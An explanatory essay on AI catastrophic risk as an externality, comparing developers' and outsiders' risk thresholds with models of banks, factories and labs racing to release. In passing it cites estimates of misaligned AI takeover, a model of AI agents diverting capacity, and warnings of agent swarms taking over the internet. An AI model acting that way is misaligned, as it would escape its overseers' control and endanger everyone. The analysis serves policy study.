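# Do the people who gain from AI also bear its catastrophic risks?

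## The objection that developers gain while others bear the risk

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also mostly decide when to release them. Their staff test each new system and judge whether it is safe enough to sell access to. Some researchers, including several who work at these companies, think a future system could kill or overpower most of humanity. Critics therefore object to leaving the judgment with developers, because they think developers collect the gains from a release while everyone else bears the danger. This is the externality objection, named after the economists' term for harms and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.

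Barnes (2024) makes this objection in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide written for Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. Barnes argues that AI companies stand to earn enormous profits while "the costs these systems impose are borne by society at large". Barnes compares these companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers and to large banks whose failure endangers the whole financial system, and adds that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to cut corners on safety.

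An AI developer about to release a system looks more like a bank that takes on too much risk than a polluting factory. The factory does fairly certain harm to people downstream, and its owners can live upstream. The bank may do no harm at all. Its shareholders and managers profit if its bets pay off. If the bets fail, the shareholders lose their stake, and depositors, borrowers and taxpayers may absorb much of the rest of the loss. Releasing an AI system similarly creates a chance of disaster, and some of the harm would fall on the developer too.

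Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a leading AI textbook, accused governments of letting private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He blames governments partly because he thinks the chief executives would like to stop. In his view, none of them can stop alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive.

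Jacob Coxon made the same charge in September 2026, on resigning from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. The two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Coxon wrote in a statement that appears in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) Both images also put the developers at risk, since "every human being on earth" includes the executives, and in an ordinary game of Russian roulette the player points the gun at his own head. Defenders of developers use this point to argue that the people who gain and the people at risk are largely the same.

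### What makes a danger an externality

The economist Arthur Pigou laid out the idea behind this objection in 1920, using factory smoke as one example. A factory owner pays for coal and labor but not for the damage smoke does to the neighbors, so the goods are priced too low and the factory makes more of them than it would if the owner paid the full cost. Pigou thought a tax could sometimes correct this. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They describe an externality as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect and that the people who cause it do not fully bear.

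For decisions about release, it is more useful to define an externality slightly more broadly, as an effect of a decision on people whose gains or losses the decider does not take into account. The effect can be good or bad, and the decider may be affected too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a case in which the deciders are themselves exposed. In the model, AI agents divert capacity away from useful services, and the total amount they divert affects the risk of a loss common to many firms. Each investor allows for the chance of suffering that loss but treats that chance as fixed, although the investors together help determine it.

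Insiders are the people who build, fund or make decisions about AI systems, and outsiders are everyone else. The distinction is rough, because a nurse whose pension fund owns shares in a chipmaker also funds AI in a small way, but the objection concerns people with large stakes or real control.

Some of the harms from AI fall on outsiders, as river pollution does. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills, partly because of demand from data centers. Faivre and Cen point out that such costs fall on people who live near the data centers, while demand for AI comes from far away. A diffuse global risk, by contrast, is a danger such as human extinction that would strike nearly everyone, whoever caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) draws the same contrast for the race to build artificial general intelligence,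 meaning AI able to do all the cognitive work that humans do. In the conventional case a third party suffers all the harm, whereas in Tan's model of the AI race a disaster harms both the company that caused it and its competitors.

Faivre and Cen still count catastrophic risk as an externality. They argue that firms capture the private gains from the most advanced systems and do not account for the danger in their release decisions, while the danger spreads across society and future generations. Society includes the developers, so calling the risk an externality depends on the claim that firms ignore other people's losses. Faivre and Cen offer much less evidence for this claim than for their claims about water, electricity and jobs, where they can point to bills and tariffs.

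### Two errors and the threshold between them

A developer can get a release wrong by holding back a safe system (a false alarm) or by releasing one that causes disaster (a missed danger). A false alarm deprives patients and customers, as well as shareholders, of the good the system would have done. Because tests are imperfect, no release standard can prevent both errors, and a stricter one blocks more safe systems along with more dangerous ones.

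How strict the standard should be depends on how the two errors compare. Let *p* be the probability that release leads to disaster. Let the gain be the benefit if no disaster follows and the loss be the harm if one does, both in the same unit and both compared with not releasing. The gain then arrives with probability 1 − *p* and the loss with probability *p*, so release is worth it when

(1 − *p*) × gain > *p* × loss.

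Adding *p* × gain to both sides leaves gain > *p* × (gain + loss), and dividing by the bracket gives

*p* < gain / (gain + loss).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the highest probability of disaster at which release is still worth it to a given person or group. It depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. The threshold is 50% if the two are equal, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain. The formula leaves out the option to wait and test further, which developers often have. When they do, the gain to enter is only the value of releasing now rather than later. The formula also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 10, which a cautious person might well dispute.

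A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a *p* of about 17%, so a player should pull the trigger only if the gain is worth more than a fifth of the loss. People in the industry have given similar odds. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a higher figure, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). He gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) would end normal life for the audience, and "something like a coin flip" for an AI takeover if developers built as fast as they could. At a coin flip, only a gain larger than the loss would justify going ahead. These are personal judgments about a whole industry,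 though, and nobody can infer the risk of releasing any one system from them.

The same formula applies to everyone, but with different numbers. Suppose a system's success would bring the world 10 units of benefit and its failure would do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that insiders would receive 8 of the 10 units of benefit and bear only 2 of the 100 units of harm, as we would expect if the externality objection is right.

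| Whose gain and loss | Gain | Loss | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Outsiders | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Everyone together | 10 | 100 | about 9% |

All three rows in this example can contain the same estimate of *p* and still lead to different decisions, because the threshold depends on whose gain and loss are counted. (When a patient agrees to dangerous surgery, both are the patient's own.) Insiders' threshold can be too high even if the disaster would harm them too. If they receive a share *a* of the total gain and bear a share *b* of the total loss, their ratio of gain to loss is *a*/*b* times the ratio for everyone, so their threshold is higher than everyone's exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. When *b* is greater, their threshold is too low. A company that paid for every harm but earned only a small part of the benefit would hold back systems that the world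 would be better off having.

In some industries, public authorities publish numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. Under American aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, most of which sort systems into tiers by capability and attach safeguards to each tier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk threshold.

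*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that a society must accept some trade-off between a technology's gains and dangers before it can set a threshold for how safe is safe enough. According to the paper, this step is largely missing in AI, and the technology's promoters have used the logic of an arms race in its place. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot check whose gains and losses went into a developer's decision, though this does not prove that the developer accepts too much risk.

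### The incentive complaint

The externality objection runs together two complaints that need different evidence. According to the incentive complaint, developers will take more risk than is good for everyone. It has four premises:

1. Insiders decide whether to release a system.
2. They decide mainly by what they themselves stand to gain and lose.
3. Their share of the gain is larger than their share of the loss.
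4. No law, liability or market pressure makes up the difference.

If all four conditions hold, insiders will release some systems whose risk is below their own threshold but above the threshold for the world as a whole. In the example, when a system has a 20% chance of disaster, insiders gain 6 units on average (80% of 8, minus 20% of 2), while the world loses 12.

The claim about unequal shares has some support in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on the judgments of 272 experts. The argument is that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits of its caution go to society at large. Caution is then a positive externality, so companies will supply too little of it. The experts also gave catastrophic harm a high probability even with pragmatic precautions in place, which the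 study treats as consistent with this competitive pressure. This is weak evidence, since people could expect disaster because the technical problem is hard, whatever the incentives.

Self-interest is hard to establish, and Coxon's own account of Anthropic does not quite fit it. As Chivers (2026) summarized that account in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, the company believes it is the only responsible lab and is racing to get there first for that reason. Such a company might take far too much risk because it overrates its own judgment, and a tax or liability rule that made it bear more of the loss would not obviously correct that.

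Developers now face some outside pressure. California's SB 53, for instance, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Disclosure can embarrass a developer with a reckless standard, but it does not by itself make the people who decide bear any of the loss.

### The fairness complaint

The fairness complaint is that insiders endanger other people for their own benefit. Its premises concern how a release treats people, and the developer's motives do not come into them:

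1. Releasing the system exposes outsiders to a serious danger.
2. Outsiders receive too little of the benefit to make that exposure worthwhile for them.
3. It is wrong to endanger people for the benefit of others when the people in danger have neither agreed to it nor received compensation.

This objection can still hold even if the one about developers' incentives is fully answered. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of disaster and the same gains and losses as before. On average, releasing it would leave outsiders 3 units worse off and insiders 7.5 units better off, a net gain of 4.5 units for the world. A developer who weighed everyone's gains and losses equally would therefore release it. Someone who cares only about the total would accept that decision, but someone who thinks outsiders have a claim of their own would still object, and no improvement in the developer's incentives would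 answer that objection.

The remedies also differ. In the river example, a tax on pollution that goes into the general treasury gives the factory owner a reason to pollute less, but it doesn't compensate the people downstream for the pollution that remains. Compensating them out of ordinary taxation doesn't change the owner's incentives. Faivre and Cen therefore treat correcting harmful conduct and redistributing costs and gains as separate reasons for taxing AI. Compensation after human extinction is impossible, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Anything that could make the exposure fair to outsiders would have to be in place before the release.

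## The reply that gainers and risk-bearers are mostly the same people

If an AI system caused human extinction, its developers would die with everyone else. If it worked, outsiders would share in the benefits. Defenders of developers combine these two points into a reply to the externality objection:

1. A worldwide catastrophe caused by AI would spare no one, including the people who built the system.
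2. The gains from safe AI would spread widely, to outsiders as well as insiders.
3. The people who stand to gain and the people at risk are therefore largely the same (from 1 and 2).
4. A release therefore does not sacrifice one group for the benefit of another (from 3).
5. Developers also have their own lives at stake, so they have a strong reason not to release a system that is too dangerous (from 1).

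The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made part of this argument in a June 2024 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Barnes's comparison of AI companies to polluters and banks. Barnett accepted that AI has some harmful effects on third parties, but thought the same was true of any technology. If AI could cause extinction, he wrote, "that risk is borne by both the developers and general society". He concluded that it is unclear whether developers would have any incentive to race dangerously if they were fully rational and knew all the relevant facts. That condition is demanding, so his conclusion does not imply that actual developers can be trusted.

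The 2024 comment used only the first premise. Barnett added the second in another forum comment in May 2025, replying to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). Sharpe had argued that everyone in the industry might privately think the race is madness while nobody wants to be the one who slows down. Barnett replied that engineers and investors could not push extinction onto outsiders the way a factory dumps waste into a river. He also said that the main benefits, which he took to be higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach far beyond the company that finished first. A company weighing its own interests would therefore already take into account much of what matters to society.

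### Evidence that the gains would spread

The first premise is true by definition if the catastrophe is extinction. The second is a forecast, and economic history gives it some support. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured a tiny fraction of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001, while consumers received most of it. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives his estimate of the innovators' share as about 2.2%. Innovators capture about 7% at first, but their advantage wears away.

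This pattern may not hold for AI. Buyers normally receive most of the value because imitation and competition push prices down. But Tan assumes that the first to build artificial general intelligence would gain decisive economic and military dominance, leaving the runner-up with almost nothing. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but if it is right, twentieth-century figures are little help in predicting who would gain, and outsiders might receive only what the winner chose to give them.

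Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone has something to gain from superintelligence because it could develop cures and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without treatment and is considering an operation that might kill them immediately. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Russell and others have made.

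In Bostrom's comparison to an operation, the same person faces the risk and stands to benefit. The comparison fits humanity only if the treatments reach nearly everyone. His basic calculation uses an average life expectancy and assumes that success would lower death rates across the population. If only rich people could afford the treatments, many others would bear the risk from AI with little chance of benefiting.

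### Barnett's alternative: a knowledge problem

Barnett argues that developers who share the danger might still cause a disaster through ignorance. Nobody can easily predict what AI will do once people use it widely over a long period, so developers may act unwisely even if they would lose everything in a disaster. He calls this the knowledge problem and wants to distinguish it from externalities because the remedies differ. If AI's harms to third parties outweigh its benefits to them, the solution could be a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. The solution to the knowledge problem looks more like research into how AI will develop and affect the world.

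The difference matters in the objection's example, where the risk threshold was about 9% for the world and 80% for insiders. Suppose a developer knows that its system has a 20% chance of causing disaster. More research would only confirm a figure the developer already accepts, whereas a large enough tax or liability could change its decision. Now suppose a developer uses the world's threshold but wrongly believes the risk is 2%. A better test would identify the system as dangerous, while a tax on every release would hold back safe systems too.

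The proposed remedies overlap more than the diagnoses do. Contrary to Barnett, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the situation as moral hazard, in which people take more risk because others bear the harm. It proposes measures including regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements. Transparency and mandatory insurance would also help under Barnett's diagnosis, because outside researchers could check a developer's estimates and insurers would want to know the risk before setting a price. Barnes recommends that donors fund technical safety research, which would reduce ignorance whatever the developers' incentives are.

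In the 2025 comment, Barnett extended his diagnosis to the apparent race between companies, whose cause he called "epistemic, not game-theoretic". He argued that companies choose different speeds because they disagree about how much growth is worth and how quickly the danger rises. He relied on *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which presents an economic model in which AI raises living standards but might end the world. In one version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction, the best plan is to use AI for 40 years. If the risk is 2% a year, the best plan is not to use it at all. Jones made up both figures for illustration, but they show how people with the same interests could reach opposite decisions because their risk estimates differ by one percentage point.

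However, the model cannot show that real companies have the same interests as the public, because it contains no companies. A single planner decides for everyone, and all people have the same income, gain from growth, and lose if the world ends. Jones uses these assumptions to ask how much risk a society should take. Barnett uses the model to argue that nobody can take the gains while leaving others with the risk of extinction, which is true in the model because Jones assumes it.

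Ignorance can also do more damage when several developers decide separately. Suppose the true risk is 12%, and five developers estimate it at 6%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 18%. All five sincerely apply the world's threshold of 9%, so four hold back and the most optimistic one releases its system, even though the estimates average 12%. No developer has ignored anyone's losses, yet the world takes a risk that all five would reject if they knew the true figure. Research would help by bringing the estimates closer together. Requiring developers to pool their estimates before anyone releases would also help, and would change who decides as well as what they know. Giving each developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one could block a safe system.

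Some people inside the companies seem to want a way to act together. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The request fits either diagnosis, since the signers may fear that competition would stop any one company from slowing down alone, or they may not yet know whether slowing down will be necessary.

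### Three kinds of overlap

The claim that gainers and risk-bearers are "the same people" can mean at least three things.

Group overlap means that the people who gain from AI and the people exposed to its catastrophic risks are nearly all the same people. It doesn't depend on how much each person gains or risks, so someone who gains a dollar counts as much as someone who gains a billion.

Decider overlap means that the people who decide whether to release an AI system are themselves exposed to its dangers. An airline pilot is in a similar position, since a crash would kill the pilot along with the passengers.

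Proportional overlap means that the ratio of gain to possible loss is the same for everyone, though the amounts can differ. Someone who stands to gain ten times as much as a neighbor must also stand to lose ten times as much.

Only proportional overlap guarantees that a selfish decision-maker will choose what is best for everyone. People with the same ratio of potential gain to potential loss have the same risk threshold, so if they also agree on the probability of disaster, they will agree on whether to release the AI.

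Group overlap and decider overlap don't guarantee this, even together. In the earlier example, everyone, including the deciders, stood to gain from success and was exposed to the risk. But the insiders' gain was four times their loss, while the outsiders' gain was about a fiftieth of their loss.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, raised this difficulty two years before Barnett's comment. Grace argues that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is good for society. In one of her examples, a person must either deploy the largest model yet or try to cancel the project. They think there is a 1% chance that the model is the dangerous one, and they value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their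 own career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, and canceling would badly damage their career, so they deploy the model.

The example depends heavily on that factor of ten. Someone who valued survival, including their own and their family's, at a thousand careers would count the same 1% chance as a loss of ten careers and would cancel the project. Decider overlap can therefore restrain a developer a great deal, but how much depends on what the developer would give up to stay alive, not just on whether they are exposed to the danger.

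The historical figure that supports wide gains is also consistent with very uneven ones. Suppose innovators capture 2.2% of the gains from AI and divide it equally among ten million employees and shareholders, while the other 97.8% is divided equally among all eight billion people alive. Each insider then receives about 19 times as much as each outsider, though both stand to lose one life. The ratio of monetary gain to possible loss therefore differs greatly between them, even though outsiders as a group receive nearly all the gains.

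Receiving 19 times as much money does not make a person 19 times better off. Jones points out that extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, so the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for more of it. This could shrink the gap between insiders and outsiders, or even reverse it for some people, but it would make all the ratios equal only by coincidence.

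### Five cases

Suppose a factory pollutes the water of a village downstream. The owner receives the profit, and the villagers drink the polluted water. None of the three overlaps holds. If the owner moves into the village, there is decider overlap, because the owner drinks the water too. But the owner still keeps all the profit and bears only one household's share of the pollution, so the factory may go on polluting more than the village as a whole would accept.

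Nearly everyone on a road gains from driving and faces danger from other drivers, so group overlap holds. Decider overlap also holds, because each driver decides how to drive. If the drivers have similar cars and travel similar distances, proportional overlap roughly holds for driving as a whole. It fails for one driver's decision to speed, because that driver gets all the time saved while other people bear part of the added danger. AI may be similar, in that AI as a whole could benefit everyone in proportion to their exposure to its risks while most of the profit from releasing a system a month earlier goes to one company.

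Suppose a vaccine for infants has rare side effects. The infants receive the protection and run the risk, so there is group overlap. If they are equally healthy and nobody can tell which of them will react badly, there is roughly proportional overlap too. The parents and health officials who decide don't receive the injection, so there is no decider overlap. But they can still take the infants' losses into account, because parents care about their children and officials have duties to them, so nobody takes the lack of decider overlap as proof that they will decide badly.

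Suppose a bank holds 90 units of money from uninsured depositors and 10 from shareholders. Its managers, who own shares, are considering a bet with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 40. A win brings the shareholders 19 and the depositors 1 in extra interest. A loss wipes out the shareholders' 10 and costs the depositors 30. Group overlap and decider overlap both hold, but on average the bet earns the shareholders 4.5 and costs the depositors 14.5, so managers who think like shareholders will take it.

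For an AI system that might end humanity, decider overlap holds because the developers would die too. Group overlap holds if nearly everyone gains. Proportional overlap probably fails, because insiders receive profits, status and influence on top of the benefits everyone shares, but stand to lose about as much as anyone else.

| Case | Group overlap | Decider overlap | Proportional overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
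| Factory upstream of a village | No | No | No |
| Motorists on one road | Yes | Yes | Roughly for driving as a whole, but not for one driver's speeding |
| Vaccine for infants | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Bank and its depositors | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI system that might end humanity | Yes, if the gains spread widely | Yes | Probably not |

Barnett is right that extinction risk differs from the factory's pollution. But Barnes also compared AI to the bank, and the table shows the same pattern for both. Barnett's point doesn't answer that part of the comparison.

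### Which complaint each premise answers

The main answer to the incentive complaint is the premise that a catastrophe would spare no one. If developers share the danger, they bear some of the loss, but this fully answers the complaint only if their share of the loss is at least as large as their share of the gain. The premise that the gains are spread widely also helps, because insiders gain less from taking the risk when more of the benefit goes to outsiders.

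The fairness complaint is that insiders endanger outsiders for their own benefit. The main answer to it is the premise that the gains would spread widely, since a large enough benefit to outsiders could make the risk worthwhile for them. The developers' own exposure to the risk does little to answer the complaint, just as a drunk driver's death in a crash does not compensate the passengers.

Outsiders can gain on average without getting a proportional share of the benefit. In the running example, they lose 3 units on average if the chance of disaster is 5%, but gain 1 unit if it is 1%, even though insiders still take four-fifths of the benefit. An outsider might resent that division but could no longer complain that the release made outsiders worse off on average. Some outsiders might still lose, and none has agreed to the risk, so part of the fairness complaint remains.

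Both answers work only if the danger is diffuse, so that it falls on developers along with everyone else. If a system raises electricity bills near a data center or helps criminals rob particular people, the developers can escape the harm, and the first premise is false. One system can pose both kinds of danger. Suppose it has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing a smaller disaster that mostly hurts outsiders. The developers' own exposure gives them much less reason to worry about the smaller disaster than about extinction.

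A diffuse danger can still be an externality. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, describes a series of cases, starting with a noisy bakery. The bakery can pay its few neighbors or give them free bread, and a neighbor who hates the noise can move away. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, it cannot bargain with every resident, but the city's government can step in. If the pollution spreads around the world, no single government can deal with it, and countries have to cooperate. The baker breathes the polluted air too, but everyone else is still harmed. The essay treats AI as an even harder case, because people also disagree about whether the effects will be harmful and when they will arrive.

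## Whether facing the same danger aligns a developer's incentives with everyone's

A developer who would die in a disaster has a reason to be careful. Whether that makes the developer careful enough depends on how much they would gain from success compared with what they would lose.

### The ratio condition

Let *r* be a person's gain divided by their possible loss. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier threshold formula by the loss gives

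risk threshold = *r* / (1 + *r*).

A larger *r* always gives a higher threshold, so a developer and society have the same threshold only if they have the same *r*. Society's *r* is the total gain divided by the total loss, which equals the average of everyone's individual ratios, weighted by how much each person has to lose. In an extinction everyone loses one life, so if all lives count equally, this is the ordinary average. A developer's threshold then matches society's only if the developer's ratio of gain to loss equals that average.

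Suppose a founder decides on a release for a community of 1,000 people, and a disaster would kill them all, including the founder. The founder would gain half as much from success as they would lose by dying, so *r* is 0.5 and the founder accepts a risk of up to 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. Each of the other 999 people would gain only 2% as much from success as they would lose by dying, so they accept a risk of up to 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. The founder barely changes the average, so the community's threshold is also about 2%.

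If the risk is 1%, everyone wants the release, and if it is 40%, nobody does. Between 2% and 33%, the founder goes ahead against everyone else's interests. At a risk of 20%, the founder gains the equivalent of 0.2 of a life on average (80% of 0.5, minus 20% of 1), while the others lose an average of 0.184 of a life each, or about 184 lives in total.

Exposure to the danger restrains this founder, who would otherwise accept any risk. The founder would refuse the coin flip that Christiano described but would accept Hubinger's 10% risk, which is five times what the community would accept.

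Now reverse the ratios. The founder already has a good life and would gain only 2% of what death would cost, while each of the others would gain half, perhaps because many are ill and the system could find cures. The founder now stops at about 2%, although the community would accept about 33%. At a risk of 10%, the founder holds back a system that would benefit each of the others by the equivalent of 0.35 of a life on average. (Why a real founder's ratio might be high or low is a question about wealth and protection.)

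Economists can also estimate the gap between private and social costs in dollars. They infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks, as the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh explains in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). For example, people who will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death implicitly value their lives at $10 million each. At that value, a 1% risk of extinction costs a founder $100,000 and costs everyone now alive a combined $800 trillion. A very rich founder might value survival at 100 times as much, but even then the risk would cost the founder $10 million, a small sum next to a stake worth billions.

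Caring about other people could correct the founder's threshold much more than exposure does. In the first example, if the founder gives each of the other 999 people's gains and losses 1% of the weight of the founder's own, the threshold falls from 33% to about 6%. In a world of eight billion people, a weight of one in a million would lower it to about 2%, because the strangers' deaths would together count as much as 8,000 deaths of the founder.

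But few people add up strangers' interests this way. Grace notes in the AI Impacts article that people seldom give away much of their money, even though the money would do poorer people more good. Her imaginary employee, who values humanity's future at less than ten careers, clearly isn't adding up the interests of eight billion people.

### A race with no outsiders

The founder in these examples endangers other people for private gain. The problem can persist even with no outsiders, when everyone is a developer and has the same ratio.

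Suppose the only people in the world are five founders, each of whom runs one AI lab. A founder who releases a system gains 3 units if there is no disaster. In a disaster, all five die and each loses 97 units, so each has a risk threshold of 3%. Each release adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If only one lab releases, its founder gains 1 unit on average (98% of 3, minus 2% of 97), so releasing is worthwhile.

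If all five labs release, the chance that none of the systems causes a disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The founders then face a risk of about 9.6%, more than three times what any of them would accept. The table shows how one founder's average result depends on what the other four do.

| Other labs that release | Result if this lab holds back | Result if this lab releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
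| 1 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| 3 | −5.7 | −4.8 |
| 4 | −7.5 | −6.6 |

In every row the founder does better by releasing, so all five release, even though they all understand the risk. Each loses 6.6 units on average, whereas each would have ended at zero if all had held back. They would all vote for a rule that stopped everyone from releasing, though each would be tempted to break it.

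This is still an externality, because each founder counts the added risk to their own life and ignores the same risk to the other four. A single release brings a gain of 3 and puts 485 units at stake (five times 97), so the group's risk threshold for it is about 0.6%. The founders have proportional overlap for the five releases taken together, since each would gain 3 or lose 97, and they would all reject that package. They don't have it for any single release, because one founder takes the whole gain.

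Traffic congestion has the same structure. Suppose a driver saves 10 minutes by taking the highway but delays 1,000 other drivers by one second each. Those drivers together lose almost 17 minutes. Each of them delays everyone else in a similar way, so every driver both causes and suffers delays, and they could all get home sooner if some of them stayed off the highway. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each adds animals without counting the grass the others lose.

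The five founders would stop racing if they shared the gains. If each release brought 0.6 units to every founder instead of 3 units to one, each founder's threshold for their own release would be 0.6%, the same as the group's. Barnett's claim that the benefits of AI will spread widely therefore matters to the incentive complaint as well as the fairness complaint. A lab has less reason to take a risk to be first when more of the gain would go to its rivals anyway.

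Punishment for falling behind has the opposite effect. Suppose a founder who holds back while others release goes bankrupt and loses 2 units. Releasing now brings 3 units and avoids losing 2, so the founder's threshold rises from 3% to 5% even though the danger is unchanged.

A lab may also expect that if it holds back, a rival will build the same dangerous system. Its own release would then add little or no risk, so even a small gain would justify it. AI Impacts gives this as a reason people might deploy systems they would reject if the decision were theirs alone. Each lab can reason correctly in this way and still contribute to an outcome that none of them wants.

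The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a fuller model of such a race, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the first to reach artificial general intelligence gains a great deal. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the chance of a catastrophe rises. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence is negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

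In the five-lab example, one lab's restraint doesn't change what the others do, but in the Chicago model it can. If a company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, since they have less need to hurry, and all of them can end up better off. But it is hard to convince rivals that the company will keep its commitment when they know how much it would gain by breaking it.

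### Barnett's debate about racing

Barnett disputed that AI companies face a tragedy of the commons. In his comment on Sharpe's post, introduced in the last section, he said people in such a tragedy reason that if they hold back, someone else will go ahead and leave them with the loss. He thought this reasoning did not apply to extinction, which would spare nobody. But it does apply to the founder in the last row of the table who holds back, and who loses 7.5 units without having released anything. A tragedy of the commons can arise whenever people bear only part of the harm they add, even if they can't escape that harm.

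Barnett also pointed out that AI companies hold billions of dollars in equity, which a catastrophic failure would destroy. This is a good reason for caution about disasters that shareholders would survive, such as a cyberattack that ruins the company. It adds little reason for caution about extinction, since the shareholders would be dead too. Equity also increases what shareholders gain if the company succeeds.

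Another commenter argued that competition leads developers to take risks they would otherwise reject. A company a few months behind might lose money on its models while its rivals earned high margins, so it might have to keep up to survive. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with very powerful AI. On this account, each company treats the danger from the others as given and considers only the small amount it adds, which then becomes part of the danger the next company takes as given.

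The commenter thought that developers who take very powerful AI seriously would like to spend a year or two on safety testing before building it, if they had no competitors to worry about. The commenter did not claim that developers secretly want AI banned. Most developers, including some who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, think the benefits exceed the costs.

Barnett conceded that a small lead could decide whether a company went bankrupt or made enormous profits, and that companies might therefore take more risk than they would without competition, but he doubted that the effect was large. He argued that most technology executives want ordinary profits, not control over the world, and that ordinary profits would not justify a much higher chance of dying. He also thought that export controls, tariffs and regulation slow AI down, and that the officials who impose them receive the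 political credit while the costs spread around the world. He concluded that the best pace of AI development for society might not be much slower than the actual one.

The dispute is about size, and the five-lab example cannot settle it. Its founders race because I assumed that each gets all the gain from their own release, and they would stop if the gains were spread evenly. Real companies fall in between. Barnett is right that some forces slow AI down, but they would cancel the pressure to race only by luck. They can also affect the wrong thing. A tariff on chips, for example, makes AI development more expensive without giving any company a reason to test its systems longer.

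Competition between countries adds another difficulty. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on Sharpe's post, warned that if the United States slowed down without an agreement, China would close the gap, leaving the United States less time to spare for safety when it mattered most. Another commenter replied that China might slow down too, because it felt less need to hurry or because its companies had been copying American models. Shulman accepted that this was possible but thought it less likely. He favored international agreements backed by governments with the power to restrain their own companies.

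### A test of whether companies want everyone to slow down

Barnett reasoned that if companies wanted a slower race but were afraid to slow down alone, they would lobby for measures that slow everyone, while still moving as fast as they could. In 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, and he took this as a sign that the companies did not want a much slower pace.

On September 12, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for a slowdown in AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the two executives' calls as a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

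Amodei went further in November with a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to his September call. The essay outlines possible legislation with five elements. Three concern scrutiny: risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two would directly affect speed. Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and a wider policy of pacing the most advanced AI. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

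These proposals go beyond the risk assessment for models on sale that Anthropic had long advocated. They are close to what Barnett said he would expect if companies felt trapped in a race. Anthropic also continues to compete. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said the company would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

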